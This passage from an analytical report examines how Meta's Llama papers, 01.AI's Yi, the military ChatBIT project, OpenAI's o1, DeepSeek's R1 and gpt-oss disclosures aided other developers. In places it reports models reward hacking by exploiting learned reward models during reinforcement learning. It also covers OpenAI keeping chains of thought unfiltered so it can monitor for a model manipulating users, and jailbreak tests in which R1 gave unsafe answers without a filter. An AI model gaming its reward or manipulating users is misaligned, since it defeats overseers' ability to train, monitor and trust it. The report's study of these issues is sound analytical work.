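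The paper also explains how Meta chose the size of the model. With a fixed computing budget, a larger model can see fewer tokens, so the loss first falls and then rises as the size increases, and the lowest point marks the best compromise. Meta found these lowest points for budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a curve through them:

*D\*(C) = A · C^α, with A = 0.29 and α = 0.53*

Here *D\** is the best number of training tokens for a computing budget *C*. Meta extended the curve to its own budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and got an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it used. The printed constants are too coarse to reuse. They give only about 10.5 trillion tokens at that budget, and getting 16.55 trillion requires an exponent nearer 0.538. A rival would still have to run its own small experiments, but it would know how to set them up and how far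 the results can be extrapolated. Meta also used such experiments, with help from the Llama 2 models, to predict the finished model's score on a science test, and the prediction was slightly too low. OpenAI had reported similar forecasts for GPT-4 but described its method in less detail.

The main run used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations take about 67 days without interruptions. Over one 54-day period, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled nearly all the failures and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Midday heat changed the training speed by 1–2%. When thousands of chips paused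 together, the data centre's power use swung by tens of megawatts. Developers normally learn these details by running a large cluster or hiring someone who has.

Meta describes its training settings in enough detail to copy, including the learning rate and its schedule, the points at which it doubled the amount of text processed per step, and the six stages in which it raised the model's maximum input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Post-training took six rounds. In each, the current model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt, a second model trained on human preferences picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Meta then trained it directly on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Meta had also tried a more elaborate reinforcement-learning method, but it needed more computing power and produced models that followed instructions less well. Publishing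 negative results like this one saves competitors from repeating the experiment.

In Meta's own tests, the model scored 87.3% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 85.1% for a version of GPT-4 and 89.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had released GPT-4 sixteen months earlier without disclosing even its size, but foreign developers could now read how another company had reached about the same level. They could not infer that OpenAI had used the same methods. Meta itself had considered a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the parameters, and rejected it mainly because it feared less stable training.

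Few organisations had 16,000 such chips, and only those could follow the whole recipe. There is also little evidence that foreign developers relied on it. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese company 01.AI, cites the Llama 3 paper and a page on the type of server that Meta had used, but this shows only that 01.AI's researchers knew the paper.

### Yi: a borrowed design and a new model

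The computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023, and on 2 November that year the company released its first models, Yi, with 6 and 34 billion parameters. Soon afterwards a developer writing as ehartford pointed out on Hugging Face that Yi had exactly the same architecture as Llama, apart from the names of two tensors (tables of weights). He liked the model and wanted the names changed only so that existing software would run it.

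Chinese media treated the discovery as a scandal. Richard Lin, who ran 01.AI's open-source work, posted an apology on the same page, explaining that engineers had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, the company denied trying to hide where the design came from. In February 2024 the *New York Times* reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training Llama with new data, which would mean that it started from Meta's weights.

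The available evidence suggests that 01.AI did not build its Yi models from Llama's weights. In its technical report, *Yi* (2024), 01.AI states that it based its code on Llama's implementation but pretrained the models from scratch. For the larger model, Yi-34B, the matrix sizes support the claim of pretraining from scratch. Yi-34B has a hidden dimension of 7,168, while the Llama models published by then had 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 or 8,192, so none of their weight matrices would fit. The tokenizer was also new, with 64,000 entries, twice as many as Llama 2's.

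| Component | Taken from Llama | 01.AI's own |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Type and order of the layers, and the code that defines them | Width and depth of the 34-billion-parameter model; a memory-saving form of attention that Llama 2 used only in its largest version |
| Tokenizer | Nothing specific | A list of 64,000 tokens suited to Chinese and English |
| Pretraining data | Nothing; Meta had not released its data | 3.1 trillion tokens in Chinese and English |
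| Weights | None, according to 01.AI | Trained from scratch |
| Fine-tuning | A published finding that small, carefully checked datasets work well | Fewer than 10,000 dialogues, each checked by engineers |
| Surrounding software | Tools that others had written for Llama | Systems for scheduling and recovering training jobs |

Training Yi-34B took about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the *6ND* rule, twice as much as GPT-3. 01.AI's engineers also had to clean the data. Chinese web pages contained a particularly high share of pornography and gambling, which simple word lists missed, so the engineers trained classifiers to score each document for quality, coherence and safety. The differences between Yi-34B's results and Llama 2's follow from the data. In 01.AI's tests, Yi-34B scored 81.4% on a set of Chinese exams, compared with 50.1% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On a set of hard reasoning tasks,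 it scored 54.3% to Llama 2's 64.9%.

EleutherAI, the volunteer group that had tried to replicate GPT-3, published a reply to the *New York Times* arguing that even the borrowed architecture was hardly Meta's. Google researchers had introduced the activation function (the step that lets a layer do more than multiply and add) and the memory-saving attention. Llama's method of tracking word order came from Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, in 2021. Meta had combined parts from published research and had withheld the data and training code, which were harder to replace.

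Without Llama, 01.AI could therefore still have trained a model like Yi, but it would have had to choose among the published components and test whether they worked together at this size. Meta had already done both for Llama. On its project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, 01.AI credits Llama with reducing the effort of building from scratch and giving it access to the same tools. How much time this saved is uncertain. TechNode (2023) dates the company's founding to June, five months before Yi's release, which suggests that it had little time to experiment with the design. Judging by Cottier's estimates of how much time GPT-3's training code would have saved other developers, a few weeks seems reasonable. Both 01.AI and EleutherAI had an interest in playing down Yi's reliance on Llama, since 01.AI wanted credit for its work and EleutherAI supports open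 research, but the matrix sizes can be checked without relying on either organization's account.

The episode also exposed a weakness in the licence, because 01.AI could go on using Llama's design without accepting Meta's conditions. On ehartford's page, another user argued that Llama 2's terms covered its code as well as its weights, so Yi would break the ban on improving other language models if it ran on that code. Hugging Face's developers answered that Meta's licence did not apply to their own widely used version of the code.

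### ChatBIT: a borrowed model

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), published by Reuters on 1 November 2024, describes a Chinese project that did start from Meta's weights. It draws on a June 2024 paper by six researchers who had built ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military use. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army, and the others at two Beijing universities. They hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

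Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wanted to help analysts who work with publicly available information, because ordinary language models invented too many facts for that work. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online. The resulting model, ChatBIT, scored higher on every measure in the paper than Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that US researchers had made from the first Llama. The measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. Fine-tuning on dialogues in the same style can raise this overlap without making the answers more accurate, so the scores are weak evidence of the tool's value to an army.

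Reports made the result sound stronger than it was. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The figure probably comes from Vicuna's developers, who had claimed that their model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* presented the 90% in its headline as ChatBIT's own performance relative to GPT-4. In *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung (2024) wrote that the tool appeared to succeed in demonstrations. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and the researchers did not disclose whether anyone was using it.

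It is not certain which version of Llama ChatBIT was built on. Reuters and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, both identified it as Llama 2 13B. But Reuters dated that model to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, and the name in the Chinese paper's abstract is just "LLaMA-13B", the spelling Meta used for the first version. If Zhang and colleagues used the first version, they needed either Meta's approval as researchers or a leaked copy.

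Meta's terms forbid use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and for developing weapons or inciting violence. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke the company's policy, but Meta could do little more than object.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the project had achieved much. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because those trillions are used in pretraining, which Meta had already done. For fine-tuning, 100,000 records is fairly large. Meta had used 27,540 examples to begin turning Llama 2 into an assistant, and 01.AI used fewer than 10,000 for Yi. Pineau's doubt is better founded if it concerns the model's knowledge,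 since a small set of dialogues changes how a model answers more than the information it can draw on.

The *6ND* rule gives an estimate of how much compute the researchers saved. If each record ran to 1,000 tokens, the data totaled 100 million tokens, and one pass through it took 6 × 13 billion × 100 million, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes ten thousand times as much. A chip that sustains 150 trillion operations per second would need about 14 hours for the first job and more than 16 years for the second.

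This group could hardly have built ChatBIT without a downloadable model, but it could have used a Chinese one instead of Llama. Tsinghua's GLM-130B had been available since August 2022, though it was much larger and harder to run. By the end of 2023, the Chinese alternatives were probably better for the purpose. In 01.AI's tests on Chinese exams, Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model scored at most 35.9%, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-14B scored 70.1%. Llama may mainly have let the researchers start some months earlier, if they began before the better Chinese models appeared.

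Besides ChatBIT, Pomfret and Pang found a paper in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state manufacturer of military aircraft, used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming. They also found a paper on using Llama for police work. Such users gain more from a general model they can adapt in secret than from a paper on how to train one.

### Why Meta closed its leading model

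Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest case for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published the day Llama 3.1 came out. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that had overtaken its commercial rivals. He wrote that developers wanted to adapt models, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier, while Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform, as it did on Apple's phones. He also argued that giving models away cost Meta no revenue because selling access to them was not its business.

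He also argued that closing the models would not keep them from the Chinese government, because spies could steal a file that fits on a memory stick, and that it would leave universities and small companies in allied countries without good models. Meta kept to this view when the ChatBIT report appeared that November. Within days it announced that US agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security. Llama's licence ruled out military applications (Fortune, 2024), so Meta made an exception for the US government, which it presented as a way to establish American standards in the competition over AI.

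Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, again with open weights. It was the first Llama generation built as a mixture of experts, in versions with 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. Meta also announced a version called Behemoth, with about two trillion parameters, but never released it. At launch, Meta published a description of the models instead of a paper like the one on Llama 3. It also advertised a high score on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, but the score came from an experimental version that the public could not download. That June, Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI division.

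On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg qualified his position in a short essay on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI more capable than people and devoted to each user's aims. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He explained more fully to investors the same day, telling them that Meta had never released everything and expected to keep releasing leading open models. But he said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, wondered whether sharing those would mainly help competitors, and then discussed safety.

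Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, on 8 April 2026, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Muse Spark replaced Llama in Meta's chatbots, and Meta did not release its weights. On 10 August, the company returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg urged lower barriers for open models in the United States at the launch, according to the *Hindustan Times* article *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

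Commercial reasons best explain this sequence. In April 2024, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that opening a model becomes a harder economic decision once the model is itself the product. In an essay that July, he assumed that rivals gained little from Meta's open releases and that Meta lost no sales by making them. A year later, he told investors that competitors might benefit most.

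Safety may explain why Meta holds back its strongest models in particular, since a developer worried that a release can't be undone might reasonably publish only weaker ones. But Meta's public concern was about future superintelligence. Documented misuse did not change its policy, since it released Llama 4 five months after the ChatBIT report. When Meta discussed geopolitics, it mostly argued for openness, from its argument about spies in 2024 to the appeal that accompanied Muse Glimmer. The US government's position on exporting weights shifted over the same period, but no US rule required Meta to keep Muse Spark's weights closed.

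As of October 2026, foreign developers can download Meta's Muse Glimmer but can use Muse Spark only through services that Meta controls. Copies of the older Llama models still circulate, along with the paper explaining how Meta trained the largest of them.

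## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published o1's test scores but little about how it had trained the model, and it hid most of the reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had to work without OpenAI's training method, released R1, a model with similar scores. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its own method, which American developers could read.

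### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's o1 writes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps of its reasoning, before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the model, attributed o1's reasoning ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, which it said had taught the model to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and abandon failing approaches. Two charts showed accuracy rising smoothly with the computing used in training and with the computing used to think about each question. The computing scale was logarithmic, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing rather than adding a fixed amount.

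The improvement was largest in mathematics and programming. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a test for strong high-school students, with 15 problems that have whole-number answers. On the 2024 exams, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on the first try. The early version available to customers in September, o1-preview, solved 44.6%, and o1 solved 74.4%. In simulated programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th.

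OpenAI did not say which learning algorithm it used, what exactly it rewarded, which questions it trained on or how large the model was. In the introduction to o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) again mentioned only large-scale reinforcement learning. It published a few sample chains of thought from o1-preview, but otherwise users saw a summary that the model wrote. API customers still paid for the hidden tokens, which the programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called a frustrating detail.

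OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the chains of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring the model. It explained only the last at any length. The company hoped to read the chains for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating its user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the chains to follow its policies or please readers. Without that training, however, the chains might contain things the company would not want to show the public.

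This argument explains why OpenAI showed ordinary users a summary. Competitive advantage better explains why it did not give researchers or paying developers the raw chains of thought under contract. Anyone who has the chains can train another model on them, and DeepSeek later measured how much this helps.

### An attempt to reconstruct o1

Outsiders began guessing at OpenAI's method almost at once. In December 2024, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a detailed roadmap for reproducing o1. They worked from OpenAI's announcement, its sample chains of thought and earlier research. They found six behaviors in the samples, including restating the problem, proposing alternatives and correcting errors, and then speculated about how OpenAI had produced these behaviors.

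| Question | Zeng and colleagues' guess about o1 | What DeepSeek did for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model first acquire the habits? | From prompts or worked examples, before reinforcement learning | No examples for the first model, R1-Zero; a few thousand for R1 |
| What earns a reward in mathematics and code? | Probably each step of the reasoning | The final answer and the correct format |
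| How does training find good solutions? | By tree search, or by picking the best of many samples, with outside checks | By sampling 16 separate answers, with outside checks |
| How does the finished model use extra time? | By revising a single line of reasoning | By revising a single line of reasoning |

The second and third guesses would have taken the most resources to pursue. A process reward model, which scores every step, is an extra model that must be trained. Tree search considers several options at each step and explores the promising ones, as the Go program AlphaGo did. DeepSeek tried both methods and abandoned them. With the process reward model, it struggled to define a step and found it even harder to judge whether an unfinished argument was on the right track. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model. Tree search failed because text has vastly more possible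 continuations than a board game has moves. DeepSeek added that its failures do not prove these methods can't work.

Zeng and colleagues' account of o1 can be compared with R1 but not with o1 itself, because OpenAI has not published its method. They may have been right about o1. The comparison does show that a careful reader of the o1 announcement could not derive DeepSeek's method from it, and would have spent effort on two components that DeepSeek did not use.

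### How GRPO works

The algorithm used to train R1, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), was older than o1. DeepSeek had published it in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper about a small mathematics model.

The usual algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model to predict the reward that a partly written answer will earn. Training then favours answers that do better than predicted. The second model is typically about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory. Prediction also gets harder as chains of thought get longer, because the first model may later reverse what it has written.

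GRPO drops the second model. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, a checker gives each answer *i* a reward *r_i*, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

*A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)*

Here *std* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary, and *A_i* is the advantage of answer *i*. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

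Training then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over all the answers, of

*min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL*

The ratio *ρ_i* is the probability that the model now gives to answer *i*, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. Raising the total therefore makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The *clip* function limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With *ε* = 0.2, a common setting, once the correct answer is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it even more likely no longer raises the total. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, and *β* sets the weight of this penalty.

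If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, no answer is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. A developer using GRPO therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

In its first use, GRPO training on about 144,000 questions modestly raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek scored the answers with a learned reward model and limited them to 1,024 tokens, too few for long reasoning. It later found that a carefully tuned PPO comes close to GRPO's results, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to run.

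### R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. The paper's first version came out with the weights in January 2025. In September, *Nature* published a longer, peer-reviewed version that adds training settings, the cost and a description of the data.

R1-Zero starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the *6ND* rule, counting only active parameters. DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

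At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. A program scored the answers by comparing mathematical results with the known solution and running computer code against a set of tests. A second, equally weighted reward went to answers that kept the reasoning and the final result in their marked places. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these questions because, in long training runs, the model being trained finds ways to score well without answering better, a problem called reward hacking.

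R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training (the first version of the paper gave 71.0%). Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought grew much longer, and words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training but became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presented one such passage, in which the model stops to reconsider an equation, as an "aha moment" and as evidence that advanced reasoning can emerge from incentives alone.

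A more cautious interpretation is that reinforcement learning may have strengthened patterns that V3-Base had already learned, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the model's pretraining data included a great deal of worked reasoning. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and attributes a late jump in both length and accuracy to that change.

The results depended heavily on the starting model. When DeepSeek tried the same training on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their output became repetitive and their AIME scores improved little. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. The method is therefore most useful to developers that have a strong base model or can download one.

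### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well but was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought and often ignored instructions about format. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples. These were mostly correct answers from R1-Zero, which human annotators and the DeepSeek-V3 chatbot had rewritten in a conversational style.
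2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for the share of words in the user's language.
3. It used the resulting model to write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, learned reward models also scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training led to reward hacking.

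The table compares the results with those of the December 2024 version of o1 and of DeepSeek-V3, the chatbot that DeepSeek had made from the same base model by ordinary post-training. Scores are percentages, except for the Codeforces programming contests, which use a chess-style rating.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
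| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 1134 | 1444 | 1534 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 42.0 | 43.2 | 39.6 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 24.9 | 30.3 | 17.8 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 | not reported |

Training on the small set of examples in the first stage improved instruction-following but lowered the AIME score by 19 points, a drop that later training reversed. R1's score on the science questions remained below R1-Zero's. R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by only 7 points at repairing software faults, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because the tests take so long to run. R1 also answered far fewer factual questions correctly than o1, a gap that reinforcement learning on puzzles would not be expected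 to change.

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China. R1 also did well on problems it could not have memorised. It solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release, and o1 solved 80%.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek trained the chain of thought to be readable. In the first-stage examples, the reasoning is in the first person because users find that more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead to unwarranted trust. The safety reward in the last stage covered the reasoning as well as the answer, a kind of training OpenAI had said it would avoid to keep the chain useful for monitoring. R1's users can read everything the model writes, but its chain of thought is a less direct record of how it reasons than OpenAI hoped to have.

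DeepSeek reported that making R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes the base model and experiments on smaller models. DeepSeek had earlier reported that the base model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, 19 times as many, so a company without a comparable base model could not have made R1 for $294,000.

### What a visible chain of thought is worth

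DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. This is distillation, since R1 or an earlier version of it had written most of the examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 70.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, solved 28.9%, three times as many as GPT-4o.

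DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any of R1's examples, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on those examples, which took far less computing.

The difference of about 26 points gives some idea of what OpenAI was protecting. If o1's chains had been visible, a competitor could have trained a mid-sized model on them and got better results than by running the whole reinforcement-learning process itself. But in distillation, as Zeng and colleagues had pointed out, the teacher's ability limits the student's, so a developer that wants to go beyond the teacher still needs to learn the method.

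### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including training other models on the outputs. It also published code for running the models, but not the code for training them. In the longer version of the paper, DeepSeek promises to release the training data, but the address it gives is the unfilled placeholder "xxx". DeepSeek's own service runs a safety filter that downloaded copies lack. In the company's tests with prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it.

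Sapkota, Raza and Karkee (2025) concluded in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and other SoTA* that R1 was open-weight rather than open source because outsiders had neither its training data nor its methods. They were right about the data but too harsh about the methods. Even the first version of the R1 paper gave the GRPO formula, the rewards and the order of the training stages, though it left out many settings that an engineer would need.

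R1-Zero's training cannot be repeated exactly even from the longer version. According to that version, the training went through its questions 1.6 times. At 32 questions a step for 10,400 steps, this implies about 208,000 different questions, but the paper's data description lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. That list may describe R1's training instead of R1-Zero's.

### Reproductions

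The first reproductions appeared within days and were small. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle for less than $30 and saw it begin to check its own work. This confirmed, for one narrow task, that the basic effect did not depend on anything secret. Hugging Face started the Open R1 project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. By May 2025 the project had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs that roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. This confirmed DeepSeek's distillation results but not its reinforcement learning results.

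A team from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Tsinghua University made the most demanding attempt. In March 2025 they reported that their first GRPO run on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 30% on AIME, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. They suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted important details. They then made several changes to the method, called the new version DAPO, and reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They also released their code and data.

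The formula for DAPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which used it to train a model on mathematics, shows what they changed:

- It discards any question that the model answers correctly every time or never, since such questions teach it nothing.
- It has a separate, higher limit on how much more likely a good answer can become in one update.
- It gives every token in the group equal weight. The original GRPO formula averages within each answer first, so a token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens counts only a tenth as much as one in a wrong answer of 1,000, and long wrong answers get off lightly.

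*Reasoning Curriculum* also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. It drops the format reward too, because earlier work found that such a reward could hinder exploration.

The second change concerns a setting that DeepSeek had at first left out. The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* discloses that DeepSeek set the clipping limit *ε* to 10, about 50 times the common value, and that lower values made the model worse. The ByteDance team had independently found that the usual limit was too tight, though they chose a value far below DeepSeek's.

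Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore examined the "aha moment" and found that V3-Base already reconsidered its answers before any reinforcement learning. They also argued that the way GRPO averages partly caused wrong answers to grow longer. The reproductions support DeepSeek's main claim, that rewarding correct final answers greatly improves reasoning, but weaken the suggestion that the model's reasoning methods first arose during reinforcement learning.

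### American use of DeepSeek's methods

In February 2025, Meta's researchers published SWE-RL, one of the earliest American uses of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had published. They used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to repair software. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, the model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a medium-sized model. A simple rule set the reward by comparing the model's repair with the one programmers had made. This avoided the slow tests that had kept DeepSeek from applying reinforcement learning widely to software, where it had made little progress.

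Nvidia went further in its Llama-Nemotron models, which it described in May 2025. It started from Meta's weights, fine-tuned them on reasoning generated by R1, and trained the largest version with GRPO. That version combined an American base model with Chinese training examples and a Chinese algorithm. The Allen Institute for AI also trained Olmo 3, its fully open model, with a modified GRPO that included several of DAPO's changes.

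GRPO was still a standard starting point in 2026. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (May 2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools in mathematics, builds on the algorithm, with a rule-based checker and no drift penalty.

These cases cover developers that publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say much less about how they train their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they adopted anything from DeepSeek. By then they had their own reasoning models, or were close to having them, and may have had little to learn from R1 beyond its low cost. The clearest beneficiaries were American companies and institutes that had chips and good base models but no published method for training them to reason.

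### How much o1 helped DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, and had shown a preview in November 2024, ten weeks after the announcement. The first announced replication of GPT-3 had taken 23 months, although OpenAI had described GPT-3 in far more detail than o1. One explanation for DeepSeek's speed is that competitors mainly needed to learn from o1 that such a model was possible, and the missing details hardly slowed them down after that.

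There is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need the details of o1 to build R1. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO seven months before o1 was released, and it had already compared rewards for final answers with rewards for individual steps. Much of what remained was to replace the learned reward model with a rule, allow much longer answers and start from a stronger base model.

DeepSeek says it did not need o1's hidden reasoning. OpenAI has accused it of training on OpenAI's outputs, but DeepSeek says any such text in V3-Base came from ordinary web pages not selected for that purpose. The web data stopped in July 2024, before o1 was released.

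*DeepSeek-R1* reports a further test on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024 and that could not have been trained on o1's reasoning either. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. DeepSeek's wording suggests that it ran this experiment before o1 came out, which would show that it was already pursuing the idea, though the date it gives may refer only to the base model's release.

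When OpenAI announced o1, it named reinforcement learning as the cause of the results, showed sample chains of thought and plotted the gains from longer thinking, which weakens the case that o1 served only as an existence proof. In its February 2024 paper, DeepSeek limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and nothing in the paper suggests that it expected useful chains to run to tens of thousands. From OpenAI's charts, DeepSeek would have learned that longer chains and more reinforcement learning deserved a large share of its chips. If o1 saved DeepSeek time, it probably did so by helping the company choose among ideas it already had, much as GPT-3 had given DeepMind "an organizational push". Estimating the time saved would require dated records of DeepSeek's experiments from the summer of 2024.

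GRPO's history also shows the value of a demonstration. The formula had been public since February 2024, eleven months before R1 came out, but other developers had little reason to prefer it to PPO until they saw what it could do with a large model and long answers. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity partly to R1's success. With R1, DeepSeek gave developers the demonstration and most of the recipe at the same time, and the ByteDance team beat its 32-billion-parameter result in about two months.

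## What gpt-oss weights reveal about closed models

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone download, change and sell them. OpenAI kept its leading models closed, including GPT-5, which it released the same week. But gpt-oss has nearly the same tokenizer as GPT-5, and OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for its closed o3 model. Outsiders could therefore search the released files for clues about how the closed models work.

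### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the larger model as a mixture of experts with 36 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,880. In each layer, a small component called a router scores 128 experts for each token and sends the token to the best four, so only 5.1 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters are used for each token. OpenAI stores the experts' weights at 4.25 bits each, about a quarter of the usual 16, which lets the model fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

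The card says much less about how OpenAI trained the model.

| | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | All 201,088 tokens: the list used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, plus markers for the parts of a chat | Nothing |
| Pretraining data | "Trillions of tokens" of text, mainly science, programming and general knowledge, up to June 2024; a filter for hazardous material reused from GPT-4o | Sources, proportions and exact amount |
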